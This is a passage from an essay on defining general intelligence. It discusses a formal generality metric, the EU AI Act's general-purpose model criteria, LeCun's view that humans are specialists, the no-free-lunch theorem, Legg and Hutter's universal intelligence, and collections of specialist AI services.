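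More exactly, this suggests that a general intelligence can learn to model many domains and make plans that cross from one to another. A stronger version of AlphaGo would win more games but be no closer to that, because it still couldn't consider the phone.

However, a system's failure to use a cross-domain plan is evidence of narrowness only if it couldn't have found the plan. A grandmaster who never rings her rival at 3 a.m. isn't narrow, because she could think of doing so and has either decided against it or thinks matches should be settled on the board.

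### Capability and generality as separate quantities

A person can accept all this and still want to know how general a given system is. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a formal method that uses one number for a system's capability and another for how evenly that capability is spread across tasks. The two numbers together can describe both a savant and an assistant that does a wide range of tasks but only simple ones.

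One way to assess generality is to sort tasks by difficulty. Every system has limited resources, so none can solve everything. A fully general system would solve all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fail beyond it. If a system solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, a lack of resources can't explain the failures, and its competence probably depends on what the tasks are about.

Let h stand for difficulty, and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at difficulty h that a system solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

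Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

For a system that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing after that, M comes to exactly Ψ²/2. That is the lowest value M can have for a given capability, because all the successes are as far towards the easy end as they can go. Any success at a harder task in place of an easier one makes M bigger. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore define the spread of a system as

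S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and its generality as Γ = 1/S. Spread is zero for the perfect case, which makes generality infinite.

To compare tests with different scales, they also define a normalised generality, γ, which runs from −1 to 1. If q is the top of the difficulty scale, it comes from the quantity

1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

by taking the square root of its size and keeping its sign. (In the published version, the expression under the root is negative for every system that does better on easy tasks, so the formula works only if one keeps track of the sign this way.) A γ of 1 means that the system solves the easiest tasks without exception, and 0 is what a system gets if its success has nothing to do with difficulty. Below 0, it does better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

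### Two assistants that each solve 40 tasks

Suppose a nature reserve has 100 tasks for an AI assistant, ten in each of ten bands on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. The easiest band includes reading a thermometer and telling a visitor where the toilets are, and the hardest includes forecasting the heron population and negotiating with a neighbouring farmer.

The first assistant solves all 40 tasks in the four easiest bands and none of the others. Its capability is 4 and M is 8, so its spread is √(16 − 16) = 0. The second assistant also solves 40 tasks, but they are the four in each band that involve numbers. For example, it can forecast the herons but can't direct anyone to the toilets. Its capability is also 4, but M is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so its spread is √(40 − 16), or about 4.9.

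| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 40 easiest | 4 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 in the first seven bands, then none | 4 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Four in every band | 4 | 4.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The 40 hardest | 4 | 6.93 | 0.14 | −1 |

An examiner who counted correct answers would give all four rows the same mark. Only the first assistant is fully general, because its failures depend only on difficulty. If the warden knows that it solved a task at difficulty 3.5, she can rely on it for every easier task, including those in subjects she has never tested it on. She can't rely on the second assistant in this way, because its limit depends on whether a task involves numbers. The second row is closer to a real person, who does almost all the easy tasks and gradually fewer as they get harder. It still scores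 0.94.

The measure doesn't show whether the second assistant is a specialist or merely unreliable. An assistant with a 40% chance of success on every task, whatever its subject and difficulty, would also have a flat curve and a score of 0. The warden could find out by setting the same tasks again, since only a specialist would solve the same 40.

How little a system's scores vary from task to task is a simple but unreliable measure of its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with their own example of two agents that both average 62.5% over six tasks. The first gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But the two tasks the second agent fails are hard, and it is consistently good at the easy ones. The first agent misses some items at every level of difficulty and gets every item of one kind wrong. Its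 scores looked even because of how the test-makers had grouped the items.

### People, rats, orangutans and flower classifiers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing and new test results from people, other animals and machines.

| Test | Test-takers | Mean normalised generality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the best route through a maze | 496 people | 0.31 |
| Continuing or completing a series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 |
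| Remembering up to 72 smells | 10 rats | 0.28 |
| Reasoning about physical objects | 53 orangutans | 0.74 |
| A battery of tests for primates | Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 |
| Two computer chess championships | 12 programs; 9 programs | 0.73; 0.41 |
| Sorting irises into three species | 419 classifiers | 0.75 or 0.84, depending on the measure of difficulty |

The letter series show most clearly that capability and generality can differ. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet were highly capable by this measure, but less general than most of the people in the study. They solved some difficult series based on such progressions and failed easy series that followed another pattern. Among the 496 people who did the mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). About 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones,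 and some of them may have used a strategy that suits only certain layouts, such as staying near the middle.

In a test of recognising distorted pictures, humans were more general than macaques and six artificial neural networks. Humans and macaques were reliably good at the least distorted pictures, but none of the networks was. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a handful of tests with different scales, and in another of them, on simple learning problems, basic learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

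Rats' accuracy in remembering smells barely changed with the number of smells they had to remember. They made some mistakes with only a few smells and were still often right with many. This counts against what researchers had often assumed, that a rat remembers smells perfectly up to some limit and then fails, as if its memory had a fixed number of slots.

The flower classifiers are the biggest problem with using this measure to settle the dispute. A program that sorts irises into three species is very narrow, yet the average one scored far higher than the average person did on mazes. The classifiers scored high because they got easy flowers right and hard ones wrong. The measure describes how evenly a system copes with the tasks in the test, so a test about irises measures only generality about irises. AlphaGo would presumably do very well on a test made of Go problems. A high score is evidence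 of general intelligence only if the test covers a wide variety of tasks, which the formula doesn't ensure.

This measure doesn't quite capture what separates humans from chimpanzees, either. The primate battery has the highest average in the table, so probably none of the three species did badly, unless it made up a small part of the sample. Apes, too, seem to solve easy problems and fail hard ones. The argument from chimpanzees was about learning domains that evolution never prepared an animal for, while these experiments measured skills the test-takers already had. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the same mathematics could describe learning if the tasks were new skills and difficulty depended on how much teaching each one takes, but they leave this for future research.

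### How European law separates general from narrow

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies something like the non-specialisation criterion to real products. Companies that offer "general-purpose AI models" have special duties under the Act, such as documenting how a model works and publishing a summary of its training data. To fall under these rules, a model must display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't mention humans. Lawmakers weren't trying to define intelligence. They singled out these models because other companies build them into many different products and need to know what the models can do.

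In an earlier draft, "general" could have meant widely useful. In 2022 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, proposed to cover systems that perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation. A program that only transcribes speech might have counted under that wording, since so many businesses need transcripts. The final definition depends on how many different things one model can do, regardless of the demand for each.

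The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform is not feasible, so they use the computing power spent on training as a stand-in. A model is presumed general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations with numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The draft threshold was 10²², according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples of smaller models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was meant for.

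The guidelines call computing power "an imperfect proxy", and the Commission corrects for this in its examples. A model can meet the computing-power threshold and still fall outside the definition because it only does a narrow set of tasks.

| Model | Training computation | Passes the numerical test? | General-purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
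| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Music from written prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Weather modelling | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The transcription model uses ten times the threshold and is still narrow, as a supporter of the non-specialisation criterion would want. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it has the required range. The European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that the figure is "not an absolute rule".

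The European Commission's treatment of pictures and music is harder to defend. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes that a large model that turns text into images is general-purpose, because it can produce a wide range of visual outputs. A model that turns text into music can also produce a wide range of outputs, from lullabies to film scores, but the Commission classes that as one narrow set of tasks. If a wide range of outputs counts as a wide range of tasks for pictures, it should for music too, though there may be a practical reason for the difference, since more kinds of product need pictures.

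The first amendments to the Act did not change the definition. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates these amendments to 27 July 2026 and describes a delay to the rules for high-risk systems as the most important change. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of a general-purpose model has the same wording as before and still doesn't specify a number of tasks.

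### Whether "not narrow" lets in almost anything

Critics of the criterion can point to that missing number. If a system is general as soon as it isn't tied to particular tasks, many things seem to qualify. A spam filter learns to catch kinds of spam that didn't exist when it was installed. The rats in the smell experiment learned to pick out the one scent they hadn't met before, a task they are unlikely to have evolved for. Few people would say that a spam filter has general intelligence, and most would hesitate to say it of a rat.

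The spam filter is narrow under the definition the criterion relies on, because it handles new examples but its task is always to decide whether a message is spam. The rat is a harder case because it can learn new tasks. A supporter of the criterion can accept this and say that generality comes in degrees, and that a rat has a little, a chimpanzee more and a human much more. The argument from animals doesn't depend on a sharp line, since its conclusion is that human intelligence is significantly more widely applicable than a chimpanzee's. Many useful words, such as "tall" and "rich", also have no exact threshold.

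This reply saves the concept but makes it vague. If generality comes in degrees, nobody can say whether GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence until somebody says how general a system must be, just as nobody can say whether 180 centimetres is tall without a standard for tallness. Regulators need a threshold because a company either has the legal duties or doesn't. Bakshi's definition avoids the vagueness by requiring competence in any domain, but that standard is so high that people may not meet it.

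It is also unclear what degrees of generality measure. Suppose one system learns ten unfamiliar board games in a day, and another learns one board game, some Welsh and how to prune a pear tree. The first has learned more tasks, but most people would call the second more general. To justify that, we would have to measure how different the tasks are, which is harder than counting them.

Measuring difficulty helps to some extent. It replaces the question of how many tasks a system can do with whether it solves everything up to a given difficulty, which doesn't depend on how anyone divides the tasks up. Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, who worked on the 2021 measure, applied this approach to the AI Act in a study for the Commission's research centre. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose testing models in four domains: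 attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They rate how demanding each question is, work out the level a model reaches in each domain, and combine the results into one measure of generality. They deliberately set no pass mark, and write that any threshold would have to depend on the context and change over time. The Commission kept computing power as its criterion. While drafting the guidelines, its AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

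So difficulty gives the criterion a scale, but somebody still has to choose a point on it. That is no worse than the human-breadth camp's choice between the average adult, the graduate and the expert. The more serious problem is the scale itself. Within one kind of task, there is often a natural measure, such as the number of smells to remember or the size of a maze, but there is no obvious way to tell whether a certain maze is harder than a certain joke. Even for the irises, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that changing the measure of difficulty changed which of the 419 classifiers was the most general.

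One solution is to call a task easy if most people can do it, but this brings back the human standard. Leading AI models still fail some of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions about pictures, which include counting mugs. On a human scale of difficulty, a system that proves theorems but miscounts mugs looks like the assistant who can forecast herons but can't find the toilets. But counting mugs may be a hard problem that human eyes and brains happen to be built for, in which case the system has simply reached the limit of its ability.

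The alternative is to measure a task's difficulty by the computation it requires, regardless of how hard people find it. For the letter series, the 2021 study used a measure called Levin's Kt, which depends on how short a program can produce the answer and how long that program takes to run. People did fairly well on this scale, with an average generality of 0.45, but they might do much worse over a wider range of tasks. Walking across a room full of furniture takes far more computation than multiplying two ten-digit numbers, yet almost everybody can cross the room and very few people can do the multiplication in their head. On such a scale, people would solve many hard tasks and fail many easy ones, as a specialist does.

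## The view that no intelligence is general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that humans are specialists whose intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and that AGI is therefore the wrong goal for AI research. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI. If they are right, the human-breadth criterion compares machines with a specialist, and no existing intelligence meets the non-specialisation criterion.

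### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as crossing a furnished room, are often hard for computers, and vice versa. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on moving around but not on playing chess, so moving feels simple to us.

They then argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess. The best programs play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. He seems good only because we compare him with other people. LeCun makes the same point in a conversation with Google's James Manyika, published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, saying that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess.

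Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people suffer from an "illusion of generality". We can't easily see our own blind spots, so we mistake the tasks we can do for all possible tasks.

Chess is an odd example of a blind spot, because people noticed that they were bad at searching through millions of positions and built machines to do it. A true blind spot would be a task that people can't recognise as a task. There may be many of these, but nobody can point to one, which makes the claim hard to test.

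Carlsen's weakness is also in his level of play rather than his breadth. He learned a game that evolution hadn't prepared him for, and he can still play it however well a computer does. Goldfeder and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying that people can't adapt to many tasks "at a high level". But if the best machine sets the standard for a high level, a mind could stop being general because somebody released a better chess program. Their other example, echolocation, is more convincing. Some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, but no one does it as well as a bat.

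They accuse other researchers of defining AGI circularly, by describing generality in human terms and then holding up humans as the model of it. In their view, a definition that covers only what humans can do isn't general, because it leaves out everything else. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" for this reason. They also reject Chollet's definition because he concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms.

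It is circular to use a human standard to prove that humans are general. But something can be general within limits without contradiction, because in ordinary use "general" usually means "covering a lot" and only rarely "covering everything". A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of conditions but doesn't perform brain surgery.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no intelligence could meet a definition that covered everything. They rely on a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem.

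### Four possible answers about two berries

According to the no free lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, averaged over every possible problem. Chollet used it in a 2017 essay to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist, and LeCun now uses it the same way.

Suppose a program has seen 1,000 red berries, all poisonous, and must now label two new red berries, A and B, as poisonous or safe. The correct labels could be any of four combinations, and the table shows how three guesses would score under each.

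| Correct labels | Guess: both poisonous | Guess: both safe | Guess: A poisonous, B safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both poisonous | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A poisonous, B safe | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A safe, B poisonous | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both safe | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The remaining guess, that A is safe and B is poisonous, also averages 50%. Adding more berries doesn't change the average. Each of n new berries is poisonous in exactly half of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, so any guess about it is right half the time. Learning along the way doesn't help either. If the program finds out that A is poisonous before it guesses B, two labellings remain, and B is poisonous in one of them.

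The mathematics is correct, but the average gives all four rows of the table the same weight, which hardly anyone would do after seeing 1,000 poisonous red berries. Suppose there is a 70% chance that both new berries are poisonous and a 10% chance of each of the other three labellings. Then "both poisonous" scores 80% on average, "both safe" scores 20%, and the mixed guess in the table still scores 50%. The theorem shows that no learner can beat chance when every conceivable problem counts equally, but problems in the real world don't come up equally often.

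The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet's essay along these lines in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply uses coin tosses to show how one learner can be more general than another even though no learner is good at everything.

The simplest predictor in the example always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A better predictor is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

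(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule starts at 50%, and after four heads and no tails it gives tails a one-in-six chance. After a couple of hundred tosses of the 73% coin, it does about as well as the fixed predictor, and it can also learn the 7% coin. But if the sequence keeps repeating HTT, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person notices the pattern and soon predicts each toss with near certainty. Solomonoff induction goes further than the person. It is a theoretical method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, though no real computer could carry it out in full.

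None of these predictors beats chance on a fair coin, as the theorem requires, but each handles more kinds of sequence than the previous one and loses little on a fair coin by doing so. This is enough to give "more general" a meaning, provided we care about sequences with patterns.

### A score over every computable environment

Coin predictors are easy to put in order. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do the same for any agent, human or machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express this as

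Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
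- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. The weights have to be unequal, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments on the principle of Occam's razor, that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58, but hardly anyone would choose it.

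A specialist scores very low on this measure. Suppose an agent earns the full reward of 1 in a single environment with a complexity of 20 bits, and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. A weak learner that earns only half the reward in one environment of 5 bits, and nothing elsewhere, scores 2⁻⁵ × 0.5, or about 0.016, which is more than 16,000 times as much.

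Legg and Hutter apply this reasoning to Deep Blue, which plays superb chess but would be useless if the rules changed. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of what it has observed and done, and usually repeats the actions that have brought the most reward. This is close to a mathematical version of the non-specialisation criterion, since a weak system that can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere ranks above a brilliant one that can do only one thing.

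They weren't sure how well people would score on their measure. Much of the human brain processes information from the human senses, which makes it "quite specialized", and they wondered whether some learning programs might do comparably well. The measure doesn't depend on humans being general, so Goldfeder and colleagues can't call it circular. They reject it as unfeasible instead, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in all computable environments.

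This objection is mistaken because the score is a matter of degree. An agent can score highly without doing well everywhere, since complex environments carry so little weight. It needs to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. A better objection is that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test.

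### What happens when the reference machine changes

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose we redesign this machine so that the program "0" describes chess against a certain opponent, and "1" followed by a program for the original machine does what that program did before. The new machine can still run every program the original could, and describing any other environment takes just one extra bit. But chess now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of one half, and all the other environments together have at most the other half. If Deep Blue always wins, it now outranks every agent that always loses at chess, however much else those agents can learn.

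Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine.

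Leike and Hutter's proof uses an environment with a trap. If the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, it never gets any reward again. Any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. They then pick a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. AIXI scores close to 0 on the new machine, while an agent that makes any other first move scores close to 1. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call the measure, which Hutter co-devised, "entirely subjective".

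The obvious remedy is to allow only natural reference machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their main constructions are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal was to judge machines by how easily they could simulate each other, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another is to require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone must still choose the standard machine.

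Some rankings are still more sensible than others. Most people could explain why a machine with chess built in is a strange basis for measuring general intelligence, but their explanation would depend on a view about which environments matter, which the formula alone doesn't determine.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues more broadly that a system can be general only relative to a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of success, and limits on time, memory and other resources. Without these, he writes, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined". He also says that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their abilities reflect a narrow range of natural and cultural surroundings. By his own standard, that claim also needs a set of tasks before it can be true or false.

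### The argument between LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. He said of humans at chess, "We suck", and attributed this to our lacking the memory to search through possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

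Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximate versions of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. Hassabis thought it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could play chess as well as Carlsen does, and that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk agreed with him.

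Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their paper two months later. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They argue that humans can do neither. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but they think humans would fall short even if brains were, because real people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

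Arithmetic supports the view that no intelligence is general. A hundred yes-or-no facts can be combined in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Most rules that give a yes or no for each combination have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the answer for every combination, and no brain could store that many.

But no computer could learn patternless rules either. If failing to learn them makes a mind specialised, then Carlsen, a chimpanzee and Deep Blue are all specialised to almost the same degree. We would still need a word for what Carlsen has and Deep Blue lacks, and most people already use "general".

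Hassabis's argument has the opposite fault, because allowing unlimited time and memory makes too many things count as general. With enough of both, a home computer from 1985 could run any program ever written, including one that learns, but nobody would say it had general intelligence. Generality should be judged by how much a person or machine can learn with the resources it actually has. The invention of the 747 is better evidence of this than a comparison with Turing machines, even though it took many people and much inherited knowledge.

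### Adaptability as a replacement for generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task that people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, not by how many it already has. They expect SAI to require systems that learn from unlabelled data and build world models, which predict the consequences of actions. They also think AI systems should specialise, so the one that folds proteins should not also fold laundry.

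This brings back most of what people mean by generality. A system that can learn every human task is not tied to particular tasks, so it easily meets the non-specialisation criterion. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is most similar to Chollet's, but unlike him, they refuse to call such a system general and reject human performance as the benchmark.

Unlike the human-breadth criterion, the definition of SAI doesn't require a system to master all human tasks at once. A system could learn to fold proteins, lose that skill while learning to fold laundry, and still qualify if it learned both quickly enough. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a low score for memory. The slogan about laundry fits the definition only if one adaptable learner can produce separate specialists for separate jobs. The specialists would then be narrow, but the learner would be general in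 much the sense that Goldfeder and colleagues reject.

They also restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. They leave utility undefined, mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions, and say the choice hardly affects their argument.

How adaptable a system is depends a great deal on how much each kind of task counts. Suppose one system learns a new language in a day but needs a month to learn to operate a new machine, while another does the reverse. We can't say which is more adaptable without weighting the two kinds of task. Counting all possible tasks equally doesn't solve the problem, because every learner would then be equally good, by the no-free-lunch theorem. We therefore have to use utility to decide which tasks matter, just as Legg and Hutter use the reference machine and Hendrycks and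 colleagues use the human range.

### Words and facts

LeCun thinks part of the dispute is about vocabulary. He told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in which he called AGI "kind of a misnomer". Hassabis agrees that finite systems must specialise to some extent. Neither of them thinks that a person could learn everything, so whether people are "general" depends largely on whether the word means "able to learn everything" or "able to learn a great deal". Similarly, everyone knows that Carlsen beats almost all people at chess and loses to computers, so whether he is "good" at it depends largely on what "good" means.

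Other disagreements are about facts. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Hassabis is impressed by how far people have gone beyond hunting and gathering. Both views can be right only if flying a 747 counts as a task we evolved to address, and in that case the range is so wide that calling people specialised tells us little.

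In a 2017 essay, Chollet imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus and asked whether it would survive for more than a few days, since the brain has built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and a moving head. MIRI replied that the parts of the brain that control movement might be like a predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance, whatever it observes, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Laplace's rule would also start at 73%, but after 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would be about 13% and still falling.

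Nobody can run the octopus experiment, but people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes using simple controls, and MIRI expects that they could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot the same way. People have also walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived. Chollet wrote that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. MIRI replied that being human is a much more general problem, which is why people, unlike octopuses, can cope with the Moon. People would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, as would any other learner.

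Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that a single AI system for both protein folding and laundry won't fold proteins as well as a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts. They point out that training on several tasks can help a model when the tasks share structure and harm it when they compete for the model's capacity. Protein folding and laundry may have very little in common, but other pairs of tasks have more, so a specialist's advantage could be large in some cases and absent in others.

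## The view that enough specialists together are a general intelligence

Some people think that a large enough collection of specialists would be a general intelligence, even if every member were narrow. A company could use one specialist to fold proteins and another to do laundry, and adding more specialists would cover more tasks. LeCun, who regards people as specialists, wants to drop the word "general", but supporters of this view keep it and apply it to the collection.

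Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known version of the idea in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He argued that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, and that no agent is intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, a child stacks blocks. An agent called Builder makes the tower by switching on other agents, which choose a spot, add a block and decide when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on others that find a block, grasp it and move it. From the outside, Builder seems to know how to make towers, but it only turns other agents on and off.

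Minsky's example shows how parts without intelligence could add up to something intelligent, but it doesn't show that any large collection of parts would. His agents also do much less than the specialists in this dispute. One that only grasps blocks would not be useful enough to sell as a program. Almost everyone who thinks that minds depend on brain cells already accepts that a general mind can have very simple parts. It is harder to show that enough programs, each built for its own task, would together be general.

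### Instincts and poisoned arrows

Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, draw a related evolutionary distinction between dedicated intelligence, which solves a set of problems fixed in advance, and improvisational intelligence, which works out solutions to new ones. Human colour vision is an example of dedicated intelligence. It keeps a leaf looking green in the many kinds of natural light our ancestors lived in, but fails under sodium lamps, which they never encountered.

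Cosmides and Tooby agree with the psychologist William James, who argued in 1892 that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. If instincts are like tools, a larger set is useful for more jobs. People usually assume instead that humans became flexible by losing their instincts.

They argue that general methods can't replace these tools because a method that works on every subject contains no information about any of them. You can use logic to work out that it hasn't rained if rain makes the ground wet and the ground is dry, but not to decide which berries to try first. Without knowledge of the subject, there are soon too many possibilities to consider. Someone planning ten steps, with ten options at each, has ten billion plans to compare. An instinct that rules out seven of the ten options at every step leaves 59,049.

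Evolution therefore seems to produce either "general ineptitude or narrow competences", but people avoid both. The !Kung San of southern Africa tip their hunting arrows with poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. Natural selection can't have produced an instinct for this, because the link between beetles and arrow poison didn't hold in enough places for enough generations.

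Cosmides and Tooby suggest that improvisation might have come from a growing bundle of specialised mechanisms combined with what they call a scope syntax, which regulates how temporary and local facts interact with the rest of the mind. A hunter presumably needs something like this to remember that the poison is in one beetle species at one stage of its life, without concluding that every beetle is deadly.

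Cosmides and Tooby expect a bigger bundle of specialists to solve more problems, but they don't claim that it would start to improvise without the scope syntax. They also call it a profound puzzle how improvisation is possible at all. Their account suggests that a general mind may need specialists, but it only weakly supports the view that specialists are enough.

### Services that build other services

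Drexler (2019) proposed a version of this view for software in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He was responding to researchers who pictured advanced AI as a single, very powerful agent. He thought that a collection of AI services could provide the same abilities. One service might translate languages, another might design aircraft, and others would coordinate them.

He pictures all possible tasks as a surface, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A broader service is a bigger tile. Some tasks fall into gaps between the tiles. The most important part of his proposal is that the services include one that develops new services, which can fill those gaps.

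Suppose a nature reserve wants to identify bats by their calls, and no existing service does this. A development service could collect recordings, train a classifier on them, test it and add it to the available services. Handling the first request would be slow and expensive, but later ones would be quick. If the usual training methods failed, the request could go to a broader and more expensive service that researches new methods.

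Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. People use one brain for both, but he notes that an AI system can have either without the other. The finished bat classifier never has to learn anything, because the learning happens elsewhere. In his view, the general capacity to develop services is "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". He concludes that a broad collection of services that can extend itself is a general artificial intelligence, although it isn't a single agent.

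Unlike a fixed set of specialists, this collection could meet the non-specialisation criterion, because it takes on new tasks without anyone outside rebuilding it. But its members are probably not all narrow. The development service has to interpret a request about bats, find suitable recordings and detect whether the classifier has learned to recognise the microphone instead of the animal. It then has to do something similar for tree diseases. Drexler expects it to delegate these jobs to narrower services, such as one that chooses a training method. That may work, but if every service in the chain handled only a fixed set of cases, the collection would still have gaps that it could not fill itself.

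AI companies now usually train one large model on very varied data and adapt it to many uses, rather than training a separate model for each task. A translation service and a coding assistant may run on the same model. The success of such services is therefore little evidence of whether systems whose underlying models are also narrow could together form a general one.

### AGI as a state of affairs

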